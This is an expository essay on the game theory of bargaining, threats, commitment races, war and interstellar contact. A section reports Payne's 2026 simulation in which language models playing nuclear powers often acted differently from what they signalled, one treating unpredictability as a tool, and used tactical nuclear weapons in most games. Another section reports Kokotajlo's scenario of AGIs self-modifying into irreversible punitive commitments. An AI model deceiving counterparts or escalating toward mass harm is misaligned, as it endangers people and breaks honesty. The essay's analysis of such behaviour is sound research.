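Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short version of the proof that there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the sides divide 1 unit and each multiplies the value of a share by δ for every round of delay. Let *m* be the least and *M* the most that a proposer can get in any equilibrium.

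1. By rejecting, the responder becomes the next proposer and gets at most *M* one round later, which is worth δ*M* now. It therefore accepts anything above δ*M*, and *m* is at least 1 − δ*M*.
2. The responder can also count on getting at least *m* one round later, so it rejects anything below δ*m*, and *M* is at most 1 − δ*m*.
3. Combining the two gives *M* ≤ 1/(1 + δ) ≤ *m*. Since *m* can't exceed *M*, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

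With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder the rest.

Agents with no common idea of fairness could reach this division just by working out how much each would lose from delay. Other procedures can produce much the same division. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, a tougher bargainer gets a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, and the result is an exact 50-50 split.

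The argument still requires the two sides to share a bargaining procedure and to know how patient the other is. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explicitly assumes a clear-cut and unambiguous procedure, and strangers would have to settle on one before they could follow it. If A and B each believe that the other is twice as impatient, each expects about two-thirds of the gain and will reject the third or so that the other offers. Neither can easily correct the mistake by asking, since both gain by seeming patient.

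Even among well-informed players, small changes to the game have large effects. Each round might cost the sides a fixed amount instead of a fraction of what is at stake. If it costs A 1 unit and B 1.01 units, A gets all 100 when it proposes first. If the costs are reversed, A gets only 1 when it proposes first. With equal costs there are many equilibria, and in some of them the sides reject offers before they agree. Binmore and colleagues also show that if the sides can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each values a gain in the next round at more than 0.99 of the same gain now, every division is the outcome of some equilibrium, though they think this case is usually unrealistic. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, find that there can be several equilibria if the sides play a game with each other while they disagree, as two powers might by skirmishing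 during peace talks. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, works out exactly which attitudes to delay leave only one equilibrium, but strangers would need to know that their own attitudes were among these.

When the sides can name their demands only once, the prospect of delay can't push them to moderate those demands, and the case for convergence depends on their beliefs about each other. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, derives Nash's solution for two expected-utility maximizers in this position, but the derivation needs three axioms about how both form these beliefs, and the axioms don't follow from rationality alone.

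### Separately trained learners

An experiment from 2021 shows what can happen when the designers of two agents choose different ideas of fairness. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained small learning programs on several repeated games, among them an unequal version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones:

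| Concert | Other picks Bach | Other picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach gives the greatest total payoff, and meeting at Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. A coin toss between the two concerts gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A respectable principle supports each of these outcomes, and none is obviously the cooperative one.

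One of the learning algorithms was an elaborate form of tit for tat. Its designer supplied a principle of fairness, and the program learned to play as the principle recommended and to punish an opponent that defected. An earlier draft of the work, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs over 40 training runs:

| Principles of the two programs | Training | Player 1 | Player 2 |
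|---|---|---|---|
| Both greatest total | Together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both greatest total | Separate | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both averse to inequality | Together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both averse to inequality | Separate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | Separate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the programs separately did almost no harm when their designers had chosen the same principle, but when the designers had chosen different principles, the programs kept going to different concerts.

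A second algorithm, in which each learner accounts for how its play affects what the other learns, had no built-in principle, but different training runs still settled on different outcomes. Average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, programs trained by the same algorithm also cooperated in cross-play, so the drop came from the earlier game having several cooperative outcomes. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the tit-for-tat programs sometimes classed an opponent that followed a different impartial principle as a defector and punished it.

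Stastny and colleagues then tried norm-adaptive policies, programs that each have a list of acceptable principles instead of just one. If an opponent seems to be following another principle on the list, the program draws its own principle from the list again. It punishes only behaviour that fits no principle on the list. These programs coordinated well whenever their lists shared at least one principle.

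Flexibility has a price, however. A program that accepts either principle ends up following whichever one its stubborn opponent insists on. The draft illustrates this with a protocol in which the two sides announce their lists and draw a principle at random from those on both, falling back on a default worth 1.0 and 0.3 if there are none. With the concert payoffs, the choice of list is roughly this game:

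| Lists | Other accepts both principles | Other accepts only equality |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both principles | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Accept only the greatest total | 4, 1 | 1, 0.3 |

This is Chicken again, with insisting in place of holding, so two designers who have never been in contact face the same problem as before. The experiments also assumed that each player knew the other's rewards, an advantage that strangers would not have.

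### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a way for an agent to bargain with others who have a different idea of fairness without being exploited. Accepting every offer invites bad ones, but rejecting every unfair offer rules out a deal with anyone whose norm is even slightly less generous to the agent. Yudkowsky's agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose the responder thinks a 50-50 split of 100 is fair and the proposer wants to keep 60. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer expects 60 × 5/6 = 50, the same as from a fair offer, and at any lower probability it expects less.

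This helps A and B greatly. A thinks it should have 66.7 of the 100 units, and B thinks A should have 61.8. If A proposes its own division, B accepts with probability just under 61.8/66.7, or about 0.93. If each had simultaneously demanded what it thought it should have, they would always have ended up with nothing. Deals fail more often as the disagreement grows. If B thought A deserved only 10 units, it would accept the same offer just 15 percent of the time.

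A and B can use this method without agreeing on what is fair, but they must agree on what each gets if there is no deal, and B must know what the units are worth to A. The figure of 5/6 is right for a proposer whose utility equals its share. A proposer whose utility is the square of its share expects a utility of 3,600 × 5/6 = 3,000 from asking for 60 and only 2,500 from a fair offer, so it would keep asking for 60.

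A also has to know B's policy before it makes its offer. Once A has offered 40, B would rather take it than risk getting nothing. A will therefore expect B to accept, unless B has visibly committed to its policy, perhaps through a program A can read.

An agent can gain from a greedy norm even when its policy is visible. Suppose B's program treats 10 of 100 units as A's fair share, and rejects larger demands often enough that A would average slightly less than 10 by making them. If A simply maximizes its expected payoff, it offers B 90, and B gains from its greedy norm. If A proposes 50-50 regardless, B accepts only about one time in five and each side gets about 10 on average, so B would have done better with a moderate norm. The method protects A only if A also commits to its own norm and B knows this when choosing its norm.

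### Making disagreement less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a different proposal in 2022, which reduces the damage from the disagreement without resolving it. In their setting, owners delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that makes no owner worse off, and can make some owners better off, however the representatives would have played under the old instructions.

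Owners have to design such a change carefully. Suppose the owners of two representatives in Chicken soften the crash, so that each gets 1 from it instead of 0. If the representatives treat this as a new game, holding is less dangerous and they do it more often. In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, the probability of holding rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and each owner's expected payoff falls from 8/3 to 2.5. The owners can avoid this loss by instructing their representatives to choose exactly as they would if a crash still gave 0. The representatives then crash one time in nine, as before, but a crash now gives 1, so each owner expects 8/3 + 1/9, or about 2.78. Whatever the representatives would have chosen in the original game, softening the crash this way can't leave either owner worse off.

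This proposal needs more prior agreement than Yudkowsky's. Both owners must accept the change, and each must be able to check the other's instructions, because an owner could gain by cheating. If its representative secretly held every time, it would expect 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3, more than it gets by keeping the agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe some games in which one side can make a safe improvement alone, but usually both have to take part.

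The owners must also choose among possible improvements. A softened crash might give each owner 1, or give one 1.5 and the other 0.5, and they will disagree about which is better. This choice is also a bargain, but a less dangerous one, because if it fails they play the original game.

Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé asked in 2024 how much the sides could secure without first agreeing on a particular improvement. In their model, the sides submit programs that can read each other and renegotiate an outcome that is bad for both. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the sides believe, each prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate, and each is sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Renegotiation guarantees nothing more. In Chicken this lowest payoff is 2, well above the 0 from a crash. In the division game where each side may demand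 any amount from 0 to 100, some efficient outcomes give one side nothing, so the guaranteed payoff is 0.

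## Judge deterrence: threats, commitments and private information

When a bargain fails, the two sides usually go without the gain. A threat makes failure worse, because one agent says it will harm the other unless it gets its way. Deterrence uses a threat to stop another agent from acting, and compellence uses one to make it act. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and strangers have little basis for judging whether to believe each other. Independently built agents therefore may not converge on deterrence, even though any agent that values something can be threatened with its loss.

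### What makes a threat credible

Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to seize a mine, and the defender has threatened to fight for it. Seizing the mine without a fight is worth 10 to the challenger, while a fight would leave it 20 worse off than staying away. To deter the challenger, the defender must be able to inflict such a loss, because a challenger that would gain even after a fight will seize the mine however sincere the threat is.

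The defender must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once the challenger has the mine, the defender may lose more by fighting than the mine is worth. A rational defender would then give up the mine, and a challenger that foresees this will not be deterred. One remedy is commitment, such as a gun that fires automatically at anyone who enters the mine. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that weapons are not enough to make a threat credible, because the threatener must also communicate its resolve and restrict its own later options.

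The challenger doesn't have to be certain that the defender will fight. If it thinks this will happen with probability *q*, seizing the mine is worth

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

which is negative when *q* is above 1/3. This matters for nuclear threats. A government can hardly make others believe that it would start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can take steps that create some risk of one starting anyway. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

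Classical deterrence theory, developed during the Cold War, usually treats war as the worst result for both sides, so a confrontation is a game of Chicken. Neither side would then benefit from carrying out its threat, and deterrence has to rely on commitment, chance or a reputation for recklessness. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour rejected this approach in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). They count a threat as credible only if the threatener would rather carry it out than back down when the time comes. The same requirement rules out empty threats in Rubinstein's model of bargaining.

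The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about weapons. If a deadlier weapon raises the challenger's loss in a fight from 20 to 90, a 10 percent chance of a fight is enough to deter the challenger. On the classical view, the weapon makes the mine safer. But it may also make fighting so destructive that the defender would rather lose the mine. On Zagare and Kilgour's view, the defender's threat to fight is then no longer credible, and the mine is less safe.

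Their approach leaves less room for bluffing and recklessness, but predictions about strangers then depend heavily on what the strangers want. Two equally rational defenders will act differently if one values the mine more, and the challenger may not know which one it faces.

### Committing first in Chicken

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel has committed to holding. The other driver then does best to yield, so the first gets 4 instead of the 8/3 that each expects when neither can commit and nothing distinguishes their roles. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, and each needs the other to see it, because an unnoticed commitment removes the ability to swerve without giving the other driver a reason to yield.

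Now suppose each driver must decide whether to commit before learning whether the other has. If neither commits, they play the ordinary game, which is worth about 2.67 to each.

| Before the game | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Wait | 2, 4 | 2.67, 2.67 |

The drivers again do best by making opposite choices. If both follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 0.4, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.4. Both commit, and therefore crash, in 16 percent of encounters. In another 4 percent they crash although neither committed, for a total of 20 percent. Without the ability to commit, they would crash 11 percent of the time. Being able to commit helps a driver when the other can't, but it leaves both worse off when both have the ability and know how to use it.

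Agents with the simpler rule "commit as soon as you can" would do even worse. If two of them each committed before learning of the other, they would crash every time, like two drivers who never swerve.

### The commitment-race argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents could end up in such a race whenever they care only about the expected consequences of their actions. The argument has four steps:

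1. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in without retaliating.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it fears that this will invite more threats. How the threat came about doesn't matter to it.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what a later agent does.
4. Each agent thus has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done, even though it would choose more wisely if it waited and learned more.

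"First" here refers to what each agent knows when it decides, not to clock time. Learning too much about a rival can put an agent at a disadvantage, because once it knows that the rival has committed to holding, its best reply is to yield. It may therefore prefer to commit before finding out what the rival has done.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two artificial general intelligences each modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's. They meet many years later and are locked into war. If they were dividing the 100 units from the earlier example, they would be fighting over 4.9 of them.

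Kokotajlo argues that commitment races could be a problem among programs even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, because people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas a program might do so by changing its code. A very powerful agent may also have less reason to fear retaliation. But Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and describes the post's claims as "weakly held".

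### Refusing to give in

The argument assumes that agents give in to commitments they learn about. Others have no reason to threaten an agent that never gives in. Suppose a driver can commit to holding before meeting a stranger, and a share *r* of strangers hold against anyone who has committed. Committing is then worth 4(1 − *r*) and not committing is worth 8/3, so committing is the worse choice once *r* exceeds 1/3. Evolution or culture could well produce that many stubborn agents, since a tendency to resist bullies may have helped their ancestors.

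But the driver has to know this before it commits. If it wrongly expects strangers to yield, it will commit and crash into those that don't. An agent that binds itself never to give in is also trying to move first, because it hopes others will learn of its policy and adapt to it. If one agent has bound itself to make a demand and another has bound itself to refuse it, neither can adapt.

A less drastic policy is to give in only some of the time, as Yudkowsky proposed for unfair offers. Suppose a driver thinks both should yield and get 3. Against an opponent that has committed to holding, it could yield with probability just under 3/4. The opponent then averages slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3, so it gains nothing by committing. The two crash about a quarter of the time, so the driver averages about 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by always yielding. The policy protects the driver only if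 the opponent learns of it before committing.

Agents could also make their commitments conditional. For example, a driver might commit to holding only against opponents that have committed to holding unconditionally, and to tossing a coin with everyone else. Two drivers with this policy would never crash into each other. The machines in Kokotajlo's example had also made conditional commitments, each to punish only bullies, but they went to war because they defined bullying differently. A conditional commitment prevents conflict only if both sides agree on when the condition applies.

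In April 2025 the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape a rival's influence by committing before it simulated the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. That would be enough to settle the dispute over 4.9 units.

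### Why rational sides fight at all

War is puzzling even when neither side has committed itself too early. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what could prevent rational leaders from finding it. Many familiar explanations don't answer this question. States may fight because no world government stops them, or because a leader expects to gain more than they lose, but in both cases a deal could still be better.

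Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 to each. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. These amounts are fractions of the value each side puts on the prize, so the two sides don't need a common scale of utility. If *p* is the first side's chance of winning, war is worth *p* − 0.1 to it and 0.9 − *p* to the second side. The first side will accept any share of at least *p* − 0.1, and the second side will let it have up to *p* + 0.1. If both are equally likely to win, any split that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

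Now suppose each side believes that its own chance of winning is 0.7. Each then expects war to be worth 0.6 and demands at least that much. Their demands total at least 1.2, so no split satisfies both. In general, a peaceful split exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of the war. Here that limit is 1.2, and their estimates add up to 1.4. If the war cost more, the limit would be higher, and a peaceful split could exist despite more disagreement.

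The two sides could try to compare their evidence, but Fearon points out that each may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the first side knows that its chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.8, depending on a secret weapon that it may or may not have. It will accept 0.4 without the weapon but needs 0.7 with it. The other side can offer 0.7 and keep 0.3 for certain. Or it can offer 0.4, which leaves it 0.6 if there is no weapon and a war worth 0.1 if there is one. If it puts the chance of a weapon at 30 percent, the low offer is worth

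0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off. A side that has the weapon would like to say so, but a side without one would make the same claim to get 0.7 instead of 0.4. Showing the weapon might prove the claim, but it could also let the other side prepare a defence.

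Independently built agents may lack a common prior, so they could share all their evidence and still disagree about who would win a conflict. Fearon, by contrast, argues that when rational leaders misjudge relative power, the cause must be private information.

### Deals that depend on later promises

Rational sides may also fight because they can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose a rising power and a declining one divide something worth 1 each year for ten years. Each now has an even chance of winning a war for all of it, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. A war this year would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to each side. An equal split every year would give each of them 5, so both should prefer that split to war.

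Next year, however, the rising power's chance of winning will increase to 0.9. A war for the remaining nine years will then be worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 to it, so it will accept no less than 8 of the remaining 9. Even if the rising power gives up everything this year, the declining power can expect at most 1 now and 1 later. That total of 2 is far below the 4.9 it expects from war now, so it attacks. The rising power would promise an equal split to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

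Powell finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can cause preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever gets it. He adds that a state may also choose war if arming to deter an enemy indefinitely would cost more than a war to eliminate the threat.

The inability to enforce promises may also explain long wars better than private information does. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength, so private information is a less plausible reason to keep fighting. Powell also considers Britain's decision to fight Germany. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims mattered in the 1930s, but Britain went to war after it had become more confident that he wanted more than it would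 concede.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the two sides may be unable to divide what they want, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing, because one side could compensate the other with something else, or they could take turns or draw lots. If the two sides in the earlier example are equally likely to win a war, tossing a coin for the whole prize gives each 0.5 on average, while fighting gives each 0.4. Powell concludes that the real problem is commitment, because the loser of the toss might fight anyway.

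Agents that could read each other's programs might avoid many of these wars, because they could check whether a promise would bind the other side later. But an aggressive agent could also use this transparency to prove that it had committed to holding firm, so the agents could still end up in a commitment race.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so two sides that meet them may still reach a deal. It also argues that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. Someone who knows that two sides are rational and have secrets from each other can therefore predict a risk of war, but usually not whether war will happen.

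### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models from three developers handle threats. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had larger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

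On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal stated what the model intended to do, but the action could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Once an action reached the nuclear level, it had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

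Territory moved toward the side that took the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others had only a general limit of 40 turns. Leaving out the games between copies, the models won:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
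| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint. Its opponents considered it highly credible, so they believed it wouldn't escalate and escalated against it. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it was certain to lose without a limited nuclear strike, and won by launching one. A known last turn also changes what is rational, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

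The models also differed in how often their actions matched their signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it described its unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 did what it signaled about three-quarters of the time, which made a sudden departure from its usual behavior especially effective. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. An accident then turned the strikes into full-scale nuclear war.

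This also happened in one other game, again by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war, and it did so once. Tactical nuclear use was much more common, occurring in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides signalled a willingness to use nuclear weapons in the same percentage of games.

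Threats seldom made the other side back down. In Payne's count, opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable response. For actual nuclear strikes and anything more extreme, the figure is 18 percent in the paper's main text and 14 percent in an appendix table. (Payne's article for a wider audience, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), mistakenly gives 25 percent for tactical nuclear use.) Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", or 27 percent.

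No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices.

Payne finds the models' refusal to concede puzzling and suggests that training may have made concessions harder for them than escalation. But the rules of the game could explain much of it. A side that made a concession automatically lost territory if its opponent escalated. The models were also told that a side that backed down would lose its allies or invite further challenges and, in one scenario, that whoever struck first would probably survive. In Fearon's account, there is a split that both sides prefer to continued fighting. The game had no such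 split, because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. The models' refusal to concede therefore shows little about what they would do if a peaceful deal could benefit both sides.

The game also tested reputation more than commitment. A model could announce what it would do, but it couldn't bind itself to doing it. Each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so it could learn from a pattern of past signals but couldn't respond to a new one before acting.

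The effect of deadlines is uncertain too. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, including threats to a government's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 rests on six games. If each game had been a fair coin toss, there would be about a 3 percent chance of one model winning every game without a deadline and the other winning every game with one. That would be fairly strong evidence if Payne had set out to test only this comparison, but it is weaker when the comparison is one that stood out among many.

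Within a single scenario, however, the models acted very differently. In a crisis that tested each side's standing with its allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that capable agents won't all handle threats alike, particularly since all three models had learned from human writing, including a large literature on nuclear strategy. But each pairing played that scenario only once, so we can't tell how consistent the difference is.

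## Judge a first contact: unknown aims, long delays and unseen parties

The language models in Payne's simulated crises shared a language, saw the same map, answered each other every turn and faced only one opponent. Two civilizations that discover each other across space would have none of these advantages, and most of the results so far depend on at least one of them.

Without a shared language, neither side can propose a deal or explain what would trigger a threat. If they don't know the payoffs, they can't tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of Chicken, and they can't apply a bargaining rule like Nash's, which multiplies the two sides' gains. Neither side knows who else is out there, so neither can list all the players.

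Slow replies make cooperation harder to sustain through repetition. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average, so a question and its answer would take about 400 years. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if each side gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one. A civilization that discounts the future by 0.1 percent a year gives a round 400 years away a weight of 0.67 and can cooperate, but at 1 percent a year the weight falls to 0.02 and it defects.

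### Shared arithmetic and shared strategies

Minsky argues that any creature that solves hard problems with limited time and materials needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. Fifty features in a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A creature that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

Minsky's second argument is that a search through simple processes keeps finding the same few ideas, which he calls the sparseness principle. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined the first few thousand Turing machines, minimal computers defined by short lists of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. Every machine that did anything interesting was counting, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string. Systems that differ slightly from arithmetic are useless for keeping track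 of real things. If 139 and 145 were the same number, for example, 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or far more complicated. He expects a few other ideas to be nearly as universal, including utility, which could help two species discuss trade.

Minsky's sparseness argument supports shared strategies only where the best strategy has no rival of similar simplicity. The value of a zero-sum game has no such rival, because anyone who calculates it correctly gets the same number. Most of the disputed rules do have one. Nash's bargaining rule is about as simple as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and "whoever arrived first holds" is exactly as simple as "whoever arrived first yields". Minsky expects sparseness to fail for complicated things, and predicts successful conversation only with aliens that are "motivated to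 cooperate".

Civilizations might also share some aims. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any technological civilization would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wants. But these shared aims would bring two civilizations into conflict if both wanted the same asteroid belt. Korhonen doubts they would have much to fight over. A civilization that can live aboard starships must already recycle nearly everything it uses, and it could find raw materials more safely at home than by raiding an inhabited system. Trade could also benefit both sides, even if one were far more advanced.

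Scholars disagree about whether the two sides could discuss any of this. Minsky was hopeful about LINCOS, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for talking to aliens. It begins with arithmetic and builds up to social ideas. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that exchanging signals cannot produce meaningful communication. They adopt the view that words get their meaning from use in a context, so learning an unknown language requires interacting with its speakers in a setting that both sides can observe. Both positions could be partly right. A string of pulses might show that the sender can count without showing what the sender means by "peace". Even with a perfect translation, the listener would still not know whether a promise of peace was sincere.

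### The dark forest as a game

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest of hunters who hide and shoot whatever they find. The novel starts from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the total amount of matter stays the same. It adds a "chain of suspicion", in which each side wonders whether the other is peaceful, whether the other thinks the first side is peaceful, and so on. In a "technological explosion", a weak neighbour may also suddenly become strong.

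Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, shows that the two axioms are not enough to derive the conclusion. Both could be true and civilizations could still live in peace in any of these cases:

1. Each side can verify the other's intentions.
2. Some authority punishes attackers.
3. Defences are so good that first strikes almost never succeed.
4. The two sides interact often enough for repeated play to sustain cooperation.

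Ou therefore adds five conditions. Nobody can enforce agreements, nobody can verify intentions, and no message travels faster than light. A harmless civilization can become dangerous before anyone finishes checking on it. Finally, striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival. Ou's formal model never uses the novel's second axiom, about growth and limited matter.

Now suppose two civilizations have located each other, and each must strike or wait. A strike destroys its target with probability *q*. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability *q*. Ou includes a cost of striking, but it hardly matters if survival matters far more. With *q* at 0.7, a striker survives with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, which the model applies whatever the other side does. The chances of survival are then:

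| Contact | Other waits | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1, 1 | 0.30, 0.79 |
| Strike | 0.79, 0.30 | 0.79, 0.79 |

This is a stag hunt, where waiting corresponds to hunting stag. If the other side strikes with probability *r*, waiting gives a survival chance of 1 − 0.7*r*, which is better than the 0.79 from striking when *r* is below 0.3. In general, waiting is better when *r* is below 1 − *q*.

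Some civilizations may be hostile and strike regardless. If the rest are peaceful but want to survive, mutual waiting is an equilibrium among them as long as the hostile share is no more than 1 − *q*. Mutual striking is an equilibrium too if strikes are cheap. Striking is risk-dominant, the safer choice for a civilization unsure what other peaceful ones will do, when *q* exceeds half the peaceful share. If 10 percent are hostile, that boundary is 0.45:

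| Chance that a strike succeeds | Equilibria without randomization | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Both wait, or both strike | Wait |
| 0.70 | Both wait, or both strike | Strike |
| 0.95 | Both strike | Strike |

The novel's chain of suspicion is weaker than it looks. Suppose each civilization's fear is the chance it assigns to the other striking. If it thinks that 10 percent of others are hostile, and that the share of peaceful ones that will strike equals the current level of fear, its fear rises from 0.1 to 0.19, to 0.27, and on toward 1. But nothing in the axioms or conditions justifies equating that share with the level of fear. If all peaceful civilizations are alike and *q* is 0.7, none strikes until its fear exceeds 0.3, so the chain stops at 0.1. With the same *q* but 35 percent hostile, every peaceful civilization would strike at the first step.

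Ou checked the formal results with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, so mistakes in the logic are unlikely. But Lean can't check whether the conditions describe the universe. The table shows that even a reader who accepts every condition needs to know how well interstellar weapons work before predicting war.

### Hiding

Ou's case for hiding is stronger because it doesn't depend on strikes usually succeeding. Suppose broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of being found by one in a thousand. With a hostile share of 10 percent and *q* at 0.7, discovery is fatal at least 7 percent of the time. Broadcasting then adds at least 0.00007 to the chance of extinction, assuming that a civilization nobody has found is safe. A civilization should hide if it considers the harm of extinction more than about 14,000 times as great as the combined benefit of contact and the savings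 from not hiding.

Ou gives survival absolute priority, so this condition is easily met. But a rational agent that wants moss on as many planets as possible might well risk its own existence to recruit helpers. *The game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* weighs the possible gains of broadcasting against the losses when the listener could be friendly or belligerent, and instead recommends broadcasting occasionally, at a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency may be extremely small, but there are so many stars to contact that it still supports some broadcasting.

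If civilizations do converge on hiding, their behaviours are compatible in that nobody gets hurt. But they also never trade or learn from each other, and the kind of signal search that Dr Kerins proposes would find nothing unless a civilization gave itself away.

Ou simulated two small universes to see whether hiding and striking would spread. In the first, a hundred civilizations inherit their strategies from survivors, with occasional mutations. With 10 percent of civilizations hostile and *q* at 0.7, the share that broadcasts fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in all twelve runs. Striking also fell, to 2 percent or less, although it is the safer choice in the two-player game with the same numbers. Detection is seldom mutual, so a striker mostly destroys civilizations that hadn't found it, and it exposes itself with each strike. Striking persisted when 30 percent were hostile, strikes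 succeeded 95 percent of the time and no third party could see them.

In the second simulation, civilizations grow, learn from what they see and choose by Ou's formulas. Peaceful civilizations struck 68 percent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 percent of their peers and none that were larger. Removing the hostile civilizations barely changed the share of all the neighbours they found that peaceful civilizations struck, which went from 36 to 37 percent. But that share fell to 1 percent when the attacker's loss from launching a strike rose from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of its loss from extinction.

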